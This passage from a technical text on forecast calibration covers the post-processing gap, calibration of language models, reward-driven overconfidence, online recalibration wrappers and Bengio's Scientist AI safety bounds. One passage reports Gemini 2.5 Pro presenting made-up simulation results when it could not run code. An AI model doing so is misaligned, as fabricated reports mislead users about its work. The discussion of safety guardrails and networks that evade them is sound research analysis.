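Applying a function to the fitted model's forecasts could lower its loss. Replacing forecasts below 19 percent with 0, those above 81 percent with 100 and the rest with 50 would cut the log loss from 0.42 to 0.35. Błasiok and colleagues show that if the true probability is the only forecast that minimizes expected loss, as with squared and log loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its forecasts would lower its expected loss. This condition is the batch version of no swap regret.

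The condition compares the model only with altered versions of itself, so a model can meet it while being far from the true probabilities. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases into groups, called leaves, and gives each leaf one probability. Changing those probabilities gives another tree in the same family, so the tree with the lowest expected loss must be calibrated, even if its groups are crude.

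A neural network can't be expected to represent every function of its output, including ones that jump at every point. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only gentle adjustments. For squared loss, they define the post-processing gap of a model $f$ as

$$\mathrm{pGap}(f)=\mathbb{E}\,(y-f(x))^2-\inf_{\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}\,(y-\kappa(f(x)))^2,$$

where $\kappa$ turns forecasts into forecasts, and the amounts by which it shifts any two forecasts differ by no more than the forecasts themselves. Their main theorem links this gap to smooth calibration error, which limits its test weights in the same way:

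$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2\ \le\ \mathrm{pGap}(f)\ \le\ 2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f).$$

The proof is short. Take any slowly varying weight $w$ between −1 and 1, and let $\beta$ be the average of $w(f(x))\,(y-f(x))$. Now change each forecast $v$ to $v+\beta w(v)$. Expanding the square gives a new expected loss of

$$\mathbb{E}\,(y-f(x))^2-2\beta^2+\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\,w(f(x))^2,$$

which is lower than the old loss by at least $\beta^2$, because $w^2$ never exceeds 1. (If a new forecast falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it back to the nearest end only helps.) A pattern of size $\beta$ in the errors thus guarantees a possible saving of $\beta^2$, and the largest such $\beta$ is the smooth calibration error. For the other inequality, an adjustment that shifts forecasts by $\eta$ saves twice the average of $\eta$ times the error, minus the average of $\eta^2$. That can't be more than twice the smooth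 calibration error.

If no gentle adjustment could lower a model's squared loss by more than 0.0001, the model's smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A forecaster who says 51 percent for every flip of a fair coin has a smooth calibration error of exactly 0.01, and the best gentle adjustment lowers the loss by exactly 0.0001. In the valley where the wind determines the rain, the best gentle adjustment changes the forecaster's 49 and 51 percent to 48 and 52 percent. This lowers the loss by 0.0097, about twice the smooth calibration error of 0.0049, which is close to the largest ratio possible.

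The theorem covers only the forgiving measure, so a tiny gap doesn't make the forecasts safe to take at face value. The reversed forecaster in the valley misleads the umbrella carrier every day, but its gap is only about 0.0001 if its two forecasts are 50.01 and 49.99 percent.

For log loss, the gap needs a slightly different definition, because the penalty for a wrong forecast grows without limit as the forecast approaches 0 or 100 percent. Suppose it rains on 10 percent of the days in one group and 90 percent in another, and a forecaster says almost 0 percent for the first group and almost 100 percent for the second. The smooth calibration error is only about 0.05, but an adjustment could reduce log loss by an arbitrarily large amount. Błasiok and colleagues therefore apply the adjustments to the logit, $\ln(v/(1-v))$, which is the number a network computes just before converting it to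 a probability, and cap each shift at 4. With this definition, a gap of $g$ nats keeps the smooth calibration error to at most $\sqrt{g/2}$, so a gap of 0.0002 nats guarantees an error of at most 0.01.

### Do large networks leave easy improvements?

By the theorem, whether a network is calibrated depends on whether applying a simple function to its output could still lower the loss. A network can compute such a function with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues argue that if a few more layers would noticeably improve a leading model, its developers would have added them. They also conjecture that gradient descent, which improves a network through many small changes to its parameters, would find such a simple improvement by itself. The argument does not apply to logistic regression, which has no extra layers to compute the correction.

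They call the argument heuristic, and their proof covers an idealized kind of training. Suppose a developer picks the network that minimizes expected squared loss plus $\lambda$ times a measure of complexity, such as depth. Suppose also that the family of candidate networks contains every gently adjusted version of each network, and that an adjustment adds at most 1 to the complexity. Then no adjustment can reduce the chosen network's expected loss by more than $\lambda$, or the developer would have picked the adjusted network instead. The smooth calibration error is therefore at most $\sqrt\lambda$, or 0.01 for $\lambda=0.0001$. The proof compares the network only with its own adjusted versions, so it requires much less than finding the best network overall. But nobody has shown that gradient descent on a real network meets even this weaker condition.

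The theorem also requires minimizing the expected loss on new cases, whereas training lowers the loss on cases the network has already seen. Suppose that 10 percent of the photographs in a collection are so ambiguous that the best possible classifier mislabels them. A large network that trains on the collection hundreds of times can memorize every label and assign each one a probability of 99.9 percent. Its training loss is then almost zero, so adjusting its probabilities could barely lower it. If the network also gives 99.9 percent on new photographs but is right only 90 percent of the time, its log loss on them is 0.69. Giving 90 percent instead would reduce that loss to 0.33.

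Błasiok and colleagues use the difference between training loss and expected loss to explain why a generation of image classifiers tested in 2017 was badly calibrated. Developers had trained those networks to fit small datasets exactly. Large language models often see each passage of text only once, so their training loss is measured on text they have not yet trained on and is nearly the same as their expected loss. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, add that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers usually watched the share of wrong labels, which stays the same when a network's confidence rises from 90 to 99.9 percent.

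This explanation fits the evidence well, so a developer who wants calibration from loss minimization should monitor the loss on fresh cases and check whether a simple adjustment would lower it. Making a network larger does not by itself guarantee calibration, because a larger network can also memorize more.

### Language models and the meaning of their answers

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Its loss measures how well it predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word), so the argument so far suggests only that its token probabilities are calibrated. That is enough for a multiple-choice question answered with a single letter. But a model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so no single token's probability measures its confidence in the answer.

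Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by repeated sampling:

1. They gave the model a question, preceded by five worked examples, and sampled 50 responses.
2. They grouped responses with the same meaning, using text matching for most mathematical answers and another language model for the rest.
3. They took the most common meaning as the model's answer and its share of the 50 responses as the model's confidence.
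4. Over a whole dataset, they compared confidence with how often the answers were right.

They ran more than 650 such evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, from four families including Qwen, Llama and Mistral. The questions came from two sets of math problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out intermediate steps (chain-of-thought reasoning).

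Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. This is surprising because the training loss has no term for the meaning of an answer.

The proposed explanation extends the post-processing gap to whole answers. Suppose that on questions where a model is 70 percent confident, it is right only 60 percent of the time. Lowering the probabilities of all responses that give its most likely answer, so that they total 60 percent, would reduce its log loss by about 0.023 nats per question. But a language model writes one token at a time, so to make this change it must predict from the first token how likely it is to reach each answer. It probably can for "What is the capital of France?", but it usually can't for a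 long calculation, because the answer depends on steps it hasn't taken yet.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that perfect calibration of this kind is equivalent to there being no such improvement. They also prove that, if a model can compute the probability of reaching its most likely answer at each point in a response, a small addition to the network is enough to make the improvement. They assume, but don't prove, that training finds every improvement a small addition could make, and they tested a consequence of this assumption. For five Qwen base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they trained small add-on modules to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from a mathematics question alone. The models tended to be well calibrated where the modules predicted well.

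Chain-of-thought reasoning makes that prediction hard, and it worsened the calibration of base models on mathematics by making them, surprisingly, underconfident. On the grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest majority or plurality of the 50 responses gave it. If 30 of 50 responses agree and such answers are right 98 percent of the time, the model's confidence is 60 percent, which is 38 points too low. Reasoning gives the model information it lacked at the start, which improves its answers but also means that its initial probabilities no longer match its results.

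### Why rewards undo it

Most people use models that have had post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and solve problems. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many such models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Calibration depended on the kind of post-training. The researchers compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, a version trained with log loss on example conversations, and a version trained further with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of responses that people preferred. Only the last, whose objective isn't a proper loss, was badly miscalibrated.

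Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, has a similar effect, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes why. In a common setup, a response receives a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose the evidence makes answer A 60 percent likely to be right and answer B 40 percent. A model that gives A a fraction $q$ of the time and B otherwise receives an average reward of $0.6q+0.4(1-q)$, which is highest at $q=1$, whereas expected log loss is lowest at $q=0.6$. The reward therefore pushes the model to give A every time, so its sampled confidence becomes 100 percent while its accuracy is 60 percent.

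Tests of language models often create the same incentive. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. It also cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own earlier output than when it comes from the user.

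One remedy is to put a proper loss back into the reward. The model gives an answer together with a confidence $q$, and the reward is 1 or 0 for correctness minus the squared loss of $q$. If the chosen answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\bigl[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Log loss would be a poor substitute here because an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would score 0, while an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right, given with 50 percent confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average.

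*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares this kind of reward with one for matching a calibrated target based on entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the answer. Both were used to train on factual questions. The table gives the expected calibration error on new factual questions and on the math problems in GSM8K, which test whether the benefit carries over to a different kind of question.

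| Model | Factual questions | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.0% | 32.2% |
| Before training, with chain-of-thought | 34.2% | 22.3% |
| Squared-loss reward | 15.7% | 33.3% |
| Entropy-based reward | 7.2% | 3.2% |

Both rewards helped on the kind of question used in training. The squared-loss reward did not improve calibration on mathematics, which is consistent with the theory, since minimizing a proper loss on one distribution of questions does not guarantee calibration on another. The entropy-based reward also helped on mathematics, but no theorem guarantees this. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses agreement among sampled responses instead of stated confidence. Its reward encourages agreement on correct answers and discourages it on wrong ones, so that the share of responses giving an answer can be used as the probability that it is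 correct.

### Forecasters trained on real outcomes

A trivia question already has an answer when the model sees it, and a perfect system could always be certain of it. But even the best-informed forecaster can't be certain whether a government will fall by June, so users want a probability. Once June comes, the outcome can also be used for training without anyone labeling it by hand.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) surveys several models trained this way. One model with 14 billion parameters, trained with rewards based on squared loss, matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. Another project generated tens of thousands of forecasting questions from news articles and trained a model on their outcomes with rewards for both accuracy and squared loss. Xu and colleagues caution that nobody has yet tested that model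 in expert tournaments or with real money at stake. A more basic problem is that the outcome of an old question may appear in a model's initial training text, so the model can seem to forecast an event it has memorized. They therefore recommend testing on questions that are still open when training ends.

Correcting an existing model's forecasts takes less compute than retraining it. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to take a question and another model's forecast and produce a better probability. Because the small model takes the question as input as well as the forecast, it can correct two forecasts of 70 percent differently, which Platt scaling can't do. It doesn't need access to the larger model's internals.

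Their data were 11,355 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, excluding topics such as sports, weather and cryptocurrency. They trained on 7,824 questions resolved before April 2025 and tested on 1,614 resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the training cutoff of every model compared. The small model was generally better calibrated and more accurate than standard recalibration methods, and it beat models fine-tuned specifically for forecasting. It also improved forecasts on questions from Kalshi, a market not included in the training data.

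The objective combines log loss on the outcomes with a term that rewards the model for matching the spread of human forecasts on the same question, which helps it distinguish a confident 60 percent from a tentative one. Only the log loss is a proper loss for the event, so the theorem about post-processing gaps doesn't apply to the sum. If human forecasts tend to be too high on some type of question, the second term pulls the model's probabilities up too. Dai and colleagues found that human forecasts consistently helped the model separate likely events from unlikely ones, which improves refinement but not necessarily calibration.

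The size of the test set limits how precisely anyone can measure such gains. With 1,614 independent questions in ten equal bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are near 50 percent would have a measured calibration error of about 3 percent on average from noise alone. Correlated questions make the uncertainty larger. So calibration error on world events has not yet been measured as firmly as the 7 percent for trivia and 3 percent for mathematics.

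Recalibration can also start from the probabilities a model assigns to words instead of a probability it states. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives an example in which a model assigns "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15 for one patient. After a rewording that adds no information, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. Both times, the model has a total probability of 0.60 of calling the case urgent. A correction fitted on held-out cases may convert this total into a 0.51 probability that the case is urgent. In tests on financial text and simulations with known answers, probabilities obtained this way were better than those the same two models stated when asked. They were largely stable under paraphrase but still depended on the order of the evidence in the prompt.

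### Approaching a Bayesian posterior

Low calibration error is a modest goal, since a forecaster who always states the base rate has a post-processing gap of zero. Some safety proposals require more, because they need a network to come close to one particular set of probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. Its probabilities are meant to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the result of updating prior weights on the data. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the work, suggested a prior in the blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. A hypothesis whose description has length $L$ could receive a weight proportional to $2^{-L}$, much like the programs in a Bayesian mixture. The system could then serve as a guardrail that blocks any action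 whose estimated probability of harm is too high.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue formally for the design. They require a training objective that is zero when the network's answers equal the posterior and positive otherwise. They also assume that, as training continues, the network's answers come within a shrinking margin of the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the queries it will face in use.

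The accuracy result follows quickly from that assumption. Suppose the network gives a statement a probability above 95 percent while the posterior gives it less than 90 percent. The two then differ by more than 5 points, and such queries become ever rarer as the network converges. The same argument works for any level of confidence, so a converged network is rarely confident where the posterior is not. The proof is correct, but it assumes the hard part, which is that the network converges to the posterior.

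A network trained on an objective with a single lowest point won't necessarily reach that point. In the humidity example, log loss is lowest only at the true probabilities, but logistic regression still settles somewhere else. A network large enough to represent the posterior would avoid that failure, but gradient descent would still have to find the right parameters, and Bengio and colleagues don't prove that it does. The good calibration of base language models is weak evidence that training converges to the posterior. It suggests that training removes errors that a simple adjustment could fix, but converging to the posterior requires removing every error, including those that would take an enormous calculation to detect.

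The assumption also gives no convergence rate. Bengio and colleagues leave corrections for finite data and finite compute outside the paper's scope, and recommend cautious margins and abstention in the meantime. For example, if the network's answers are within 0.01 of the posterior, an estimated probability of harm below 0.04 ensures that the posterior probability is below 0.05. But choosing the margin requires knowing how large the error is, and nobody can compute the posterior to check. Observed outcomes can expose miscalibration, but they can't show how far the network is from the posterior. Abstaining when the network is uncertain doesn't protect against its confident errors.

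Even with convergence, the guarantee covers only a share of queries. If the network is far from the posterior on one query in 10,000, a system that answers a million queries makes about 100 such errors, with no limit on their size. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such queries may exist for any finite amount of training, and they exclude deliberately chosen adversarial queries from the analysis. The paper also requires the prior to give positive weight to a correct model of the world. When that fails, the posterior itself can forecast badly, as the mixture of "always 90 percent" and "always 10 percent" showed.

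The paper's main safety theorem avoids the assumption of convergence and replaces it with a different one about the optimizer. It groups all possible networks by their loss and considers those that would cause a specified harm despite the guardrail. At any step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous network})\ \le\ C\cdot R,$$

where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous networks at any level of loss before training, under random initialization, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If dangerous networks make up at most one in a trillion at every level and training multiplies their share by no more than 1,000, the probability of ending up with one is at most one in a billion.

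The inequality is simple algebra, so the argument depends on the sizes of $R$ and $C$. Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They expect $C$ to be moderate because the training objective never rewards a network for the effects of its answers on the world. Both expectations are plausible, but they have not been tested by measurements on a trained network. Gradient descent may be much more likely to produce some networks than others with the same loss, for reasons unrelated to harm, and if $R$ is one in a trillion, a $C$ of a trillion would make the bound useless. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether, among networks with similar loss, the quantities that guide training, such as gradients and curvature, predict which networks make harmless errors chosen to stand in for the dangerous ones. If they do, $C$ may be large.

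The proposal also differs from how developers build current models, so existing evidence is of limited help. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that most safety-by-design approaches either avoid neural networks or add assumptions that differ greatly from standard training. Scientist AI would learn from scratch on data that separate established facts from records of what people have said, so that "someone claimed X" never counts as "X is true". Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning an ordinary language model on such data could provide early evidence, but this would test the data and the objective more than the claim that a network trained from scratch converges to the posterior.

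## Carrying online guarantees over to trained networks

The online theorems hold even if training doesn't converge and future data don't resemble past data. But they place many conditions on how the forecaster operates, and most deployed networks violate several of them.

| The theorems assume that | With a deployed network, usually |
|---|---|
| the forecaster updates after every outcome | developers fix the parameters until the next release |
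| each outcome arrives before the next forecast | many forecasts are pending at once, some for years |
| there are many rounds | common events supply many outcomes, but wars and financial crises supply few |
| the update is the algorithm in the proof | the update is gradient descent on a network, which the proof doesn't cover |
| the forecasts don't change the outcomes | people read the forecasts and act on them |

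More frequent training would help with the first condition but not with the fourth. Gradient descent has regret of order $\sqrt T$ when the loss is a convex function of the parameters, roughly a single bowl, but a neural network's loss is not convex. In *Low-Stakes Alignment*, Christiano (2021) argues that a similar bound should still hold if regret is measured against the best model that training can find. He calls the argument heuristic and says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with it.

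### Freezing an online learner

One part of the theory does apply to frozen models. Online-to-batch conversion turns an online algorithm into a fixed forecaster for the batch setting:

1. Run the algorithm on $T$ independent cases, and before each case save the function $f_t$ that it currently uses to turn inputs into forecasts.
2. For each new case, pick one of the $T$ saved functions at random and use its forecast.

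Because $f_t$ depends only on the cases before case $t$, its loss on case $t$ is a fair sample of its loss on new data. If $L(f)$ is the expected loss of $f$ on a new case, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L(f_t)\ \le\ \min_{h\in H}L(h)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Reg}_T]}{T}.$$

For squared or log loss, averaging the $T$ forecasts does at least as well as picking one at random. The argument doesn't cover using only the last function, which is what developers usually keep. Agarwal and Duchi showed that the data need not be independent if their dependence fades with time.

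Freezing a forecaster preserves its calibration less well than its low loss. For example, suppose a forecaster is always certain that yesterday's weather will repeat, in a climate where each day has an independent 50% chance of rain. Its average forecast tracks the frequency of rain, but any saved copy gives the same forecast forever and is off by 50 percentage points. Drawing a new copy for each forecast makes the average forecast track the frequency of rain again.

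Averaging the copies would also work here, but in other cases the average of calibrated functions is not calibrated. Suppose humid air and a west wind each occur on half the days, independently. Rain is certain when both are present, impossible when neither is, and 50 percent likely otherwise. A function that uses only humidity, forecasting 75 percent on humid days and 25 percent on the rest, is calibrated, and so is one that uses only the wind in the same way. Their average has a lower squared loss, 0.156 instead of 0.188. But its expected calibration error is 0.125, because it forecasts 75 percent on days when rain is certain and 25 percent on days when it is impossible.

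### When the data shift

The conversion also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. If 5 percent of cases start coming from a new source and the rest stay the same, a frozen model's expected calibration error rises by at most 0.05. If all the cases change, there is no useful limit on the increase.

A trained model's forecasts can go wrong even when the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, simulated an event whose probability switches between 10 and 90 percent every five units along one input. They trained a logistic regression on the first 1,000 cases, then let the typical input drift from about 4 to 24 over the next 5,000. The model was still accurate between cases 1,500 and 2,000. By case 3,500 its forecasts no longer matched the true pattern, and by case 5,500 they were high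 where the event was rare and low where it was common. The model had learned only the part of the pattern that its training inputs covered.

### Defensive forecasting

An online guarantee carries over if a small online algorithm runs on top of the trained network. The network stays frozen, and the small algorithm takes its forecast as an input, issues the final probability, and then receives each outcome. The guarantee applies only to the small algorithm, so it holds however the network was trained.

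Defensive forecasting is a general recipe for such algorithms. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes it as a game against a sceptic who bets on the outcome $y$ at the forecaster's odds. Before each forecast, the sceptic announces a stake $S(p)$ for every possible forecast $p$, and then wins $S(p)(y-p)$. If $S$ is continuous, the forecaster can always stop the sceptic from winning anything. It chooses a forecast where the stake is zero, if there is one. Otherwise, it forecasts 1 if the stake is always positive and 0 if it is always negative.

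To get a forecasting algorithm, we let the stakes come from a record of past errors:

1. Choose some tests. Each is a weight $\Phi_j(x,p)$ that depends continuously on the forecast and may also depend on the input.
2. For each test, keep a running total $A_j$ of past errors $y-p$ multiplied by their weights.
3. For a new input, find the forecast by the sceptic rule, with $S(p)=\sum_j A_j\,\Phi_j(x,p)$.
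4. When the outcome arrives, update the totals.

The sum of the squared totals changes in each round by

$$2\,S(p)\,(y-p)+(y-p)^2\sum_j\Phi_j(x,p)^2.$$

The choice of $p$ ensures that the first term is never positive, and the second is at most $M^2$, the largest possible sum of squared weights. So after $T$ rounds, no total exceeds $M\sqrt T$ in size, whatever the outcomes.

An example with two tests is small enough to work through by hand. The first test weights errors by $1-p$, so it mostly counts errors on low forecasts. The second weights them by $p$, so it mostly counts errors on high forecasts. The table shows the totals before each forecast in the climate where it rains every other day.

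| Day | Total for low forecasts | Total for high forecasts | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% (arbitrary) | rain |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% | dry |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 25% | rain |
| 4 | 0.81 | −0.56 | 59% | dry |
| 5 | 0.57 | −0.91 | 39% | |

On day 2 both totals are positive because it has rained more than forecast, so $S$ is positive everywhere and the forecast is 100 percent. It doesn't rain, which makes the second total negative. On day 3, $S(p)=0.25(1-p)-0.75p=0.25-p$, which is zero at $p=0.25$, so the forecast is 25 percent. With these weights $M=1$, so after 10,000 days neither total can exceed 100, or 0.01 per day.

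The forecasts would never reflect the alternation, because neither test detects it. A third test, weighted by the network's own forecast, would detect errors correlated with that forecast. Perdomo and Recht find the zero by binary search, and each step takes time proportional to the number of tests.

To get closer to calibration, Vovk and colleagues use many narrow bell-shaped weights, each centred on a different forecast value. They ran this version on 1,000 coin flips, then 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones. During the coin flips, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the frequency of ones so far. They fell fairly quickly after the switch to zeros, but as they rose after the switch to ones, they lingered near 50 percent, where the method had a long record of roughly correct forecasts from the coin flips.

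### Recalibrating as outcomes arrive

Gupta and Ramdas start instead from Platt scaling, which replaces the network's forecast $f(x)$ with

$$\sigma\!\left(a\ln\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}+b\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from logistic regression. Ordinary Platt scaling fits $a$ and $b$ once. The online version updates them after every outcome with an algorithm whose regret under log loss is at most $22B\ln(BT)$ against every fixed pair with $a^2+b^2\le B^2$, provided the original forecasts stay between 1 and 99 percent. With $B=2$, this is at most 0.044 nats per forecast after 10,000 outcomes and 0.0006 after a million, on any sequence. When the model's forecasts ran opposite to the truth in the drift simulation, the online version learned a negative $a$ and reversed them.

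Since even the best Platt scaling can be miscalibrated, Gupta and Ramdas add calibeating, the technique from Foster and Hart for improving on another forecaster. The simpler version works like histogram binning of the adjusted forecasts, but with fixed bins and with frequencies that it updates after every outcome. A more cautious version runs a separate randomized calibration algorithm in every bin. With bins of width $\epsilon$, its expected calibration error, measured on the same bins, is at most

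$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{2}{\epsilon\sqrt T},$$

for any sequence of outcomes. The best width makes this $2T^{-1/4}$, or about 0.06 after a million outcomes. Hart's bound is 0.01 for the same number, but his forecaster ignores the inputs. The extra error pays for keeping most of the network's ability to tell cases apart.

They tested these methods on four public datasets, using random forests, which average many decision trees, as the frozen models. In one test they sorted 12,000 bank customers roughly by age and trained on the first 1,000. Online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than the original model or Platt scaling fitted once. The simpler form of calibeating did best, although it has no calibration guarantee, and it reduced the ability to separate cases only very slightly. Refitting Platt scaling every few hundred cases worked almost as well as updating it continuously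 on the real data, but much worse in simulations with stronger drift.

*Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) uses defensive forecasting to improve accuracy as well. Boosting combines weak predictors, which may be only slightly better than guessing, into a strong one. Earlier online methods train about 100 weak learners at once, whereas the paper's Defensive Booster trains one. It chooses forecasts whose errors are nearly uncorrelated with every weak predictor and with the forecasts themselves. The second condition is weaker than calibration, which is why a rate of $\sqrt T$ is possible.

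On every sequence, the booster's average squared loss exceeds that of the best weighted average of weak predictors by at most order $1/\sqrt T$. If the network's forecast is one of the weak predictors, the booster can't do much worse than the network in the long run. The proven bound on the excess loss is loose. Even if the weak learner had zero regret, the bound would be about 0.12 after 10,000 rounds and 0.012 after a million. If some weak predictor beats guessing by a margin $\gamma$ under every reweighting of the cases that doesn't concentrate on a few, the error falls to $\epsilon$ after about $1/(\gamma^2\epsilon)$ rounds. This condition can hold only when the outcomes are almost fully predictable.

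The results on real data, processed in their recorded order, are much better than the worst case. The table gives average squared loss.

| Data | One weak learner | Best ensemble of 100 | Defensive Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.0845 | 0.0791 | 0.0800 |
| Electricity prices | 0.1957 | 0.1007 | 0.0772 |
| Flight delays | 0.2190 | 0.2094 | 0.2094 |
| Office occupancy | 0.0396 | 0.0103 | 0.0071 |

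Across all the experiments, the ensembles took 20 to 66 times as long per round. Noarov and Roth also give a version for shifting data, with guarantees that hold over every stretch of consecutive rounds, up to logarithmic factors. This version ran 16 to 20 learners on these streams and lowered the loss further on all but the bank data. On insect-sensor data with five controlled patterns of drift, it beat the basic version on four and roughly tied on the fifth.

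### The limits of a wrapper

These algorithms can't add information that is missing from both the network and the inputs. When Gupta and Ramdas ran a calibration algorithm on historical rain data without any inputs, it ended up forecasting the long-run average. If a network gives the same probability to a sound borrower and a fraudulent one, a wrapper that receives only this probability can't distinguish them.

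Online guarantees bound the average error, so they don't protect a single important forecast. Over a million rounds, one confident but wrong forecast adds at most a millionth to the average error, even if it was the only forecast that mattered. The bounds are also weak when there are few outcomes. The calibeating bound after $T$ outcomes is $2T^{-1/4}$, which is 0.36 after 1,000 outcomes and 1 after 16, and every forecaster satisfies a bound of 1.

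### Learning inside a prompt

A language model with frozen parameters can also adapt if its prompt contains the earlier outcomes, but it takes experiments to find out whether it then behaves like a low-regret algorithm. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and several other models repeated choices between actions. Each round, the prompt listed every action's past losses, and the model stated its probability of taking each action next. In most environments, including those with random losses and those where losses followed a steady or periodic trend, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than standard algorithms.

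GPT-4 failed when the losses were harder to predict or reacted to its choices. It handled a sequence in which the better of two actions alternated exactly, but not a noisy version of that sequence. It also failed when the action it had just given the higher probability received a loss of 10 and the other received none. Under this rule, a model that puts 80 percent on one action every round loses 8 per round, while the better fixed action loses at most 5 on average, so low regret requires staying close to 50/50. In both cases, Park and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. They also trained small transformers directly on regret, and these avoided both failures.

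How the prompt presents the history also matters. In runs of 500 rounds, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the total past loss of each action. With random losses, its regret grew roughly like $T^{0.85}$, compared with $T^{0.6}$ for a standard algorithm. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) varies whether agents in repeated routing games see other players' actions and whether they receive payoffs or regret as feedback. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) continues the work on training, and one of its objectives is swap regret, the kind tied to calibration.

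The models in the 2024 tests are now old, and reasoning has since changed the results, at least for belief updating. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) used an artificial laboratory with eight invented protein classes and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the model the prior probabilities, the exact distribution of results for each class and the results so far, and asked for the updated probabilities. Without reasoning, every model soon strayed far from the correct probabilities. When the models also chose the experiments, their final probability for the true class was at least 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian.

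With reasoning switched on, newer models came close to the exact answer, and one matched the Bayesian's performance throughout. In a harder version with no closed-form solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the method it needed but had no way to run one, so it reported made-up results. With a Python environment, it wrote a working simulation and its errors almost disappeared.

The regret bound for mixtures would apply to an exact Bayesian update, so these results bring a language model closer to running the algorithm in the proof. But the experiment supplied the prior and the probabilities of the evidence, which a model forecasting an election must come up with itself. If none of its hypotheses is true, correct arithmetic doesn't make it calibrated. For a model that can execute code, running one of the wrappers above is safer than imitating one in its reasoning.

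### Late outcomes and outcomes that react

A forecaster can handle outcomes that arrive $k$ rounds late by running $k$ copies of an online algorithm in rotation, so that each copy sees its last outcome before its next turn. Over $T$ rounds, each copy gets only $T/k$ turns. If the copies satisfy Hart's bound, their errors add up to at most $k(T/k)^{2/3}$, an average of $(k/T)^{1/3}$ per forecast. For daily forecasts of events a year away, $k$ is 365. The bound on the average error is 0.46 after ten years, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 1,000 years. Other methods may do better on ordinary data, but if the world changes, any method can produce a whole year of wrong forecasts before the first outcome reveals the change.

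Forecasts that affect their own outcomes raise a different problem. Suppose engineers add computing capacity whenever a model forecasts at least a 50 percent chance of overload, so the system overloads exactly when the forecast is below 50 percent. This is the adversary's threshold rule. The guarantee for defensive forecasting still holds, because it allows outcomes that depend on the forecast. But Vovk and colleagues show that the forecasts then settle near 50 percent, which is no use to the engineers. The cautious version of calibeating loses its guarantee because the engineers react to the number it has drawn.

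If people's reactions change gradually with the forecast, some forecast will be correct after everyone has responded to it. For example, if the chance of overload falls steadily from 80 percent at a forecast of 0 to 10 percent at a forecast of 100 percent, a forecast of 47 percent leads to a 47 percent chance of overload. There may be several such forecasts. A bank might have a 5 percent chance of failing if the published forecast is low and a 90 percent chance if a high forecast starts a run. Forecasts of 5 and 90 percent would then both be calibrated, but publishing the second would probably ruin the bank. Regret doesn't help to choose between them, because it is measured by scoring alternative forecasts on the outcomes that the actual forecasts caused.

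### A safety argument from low regret

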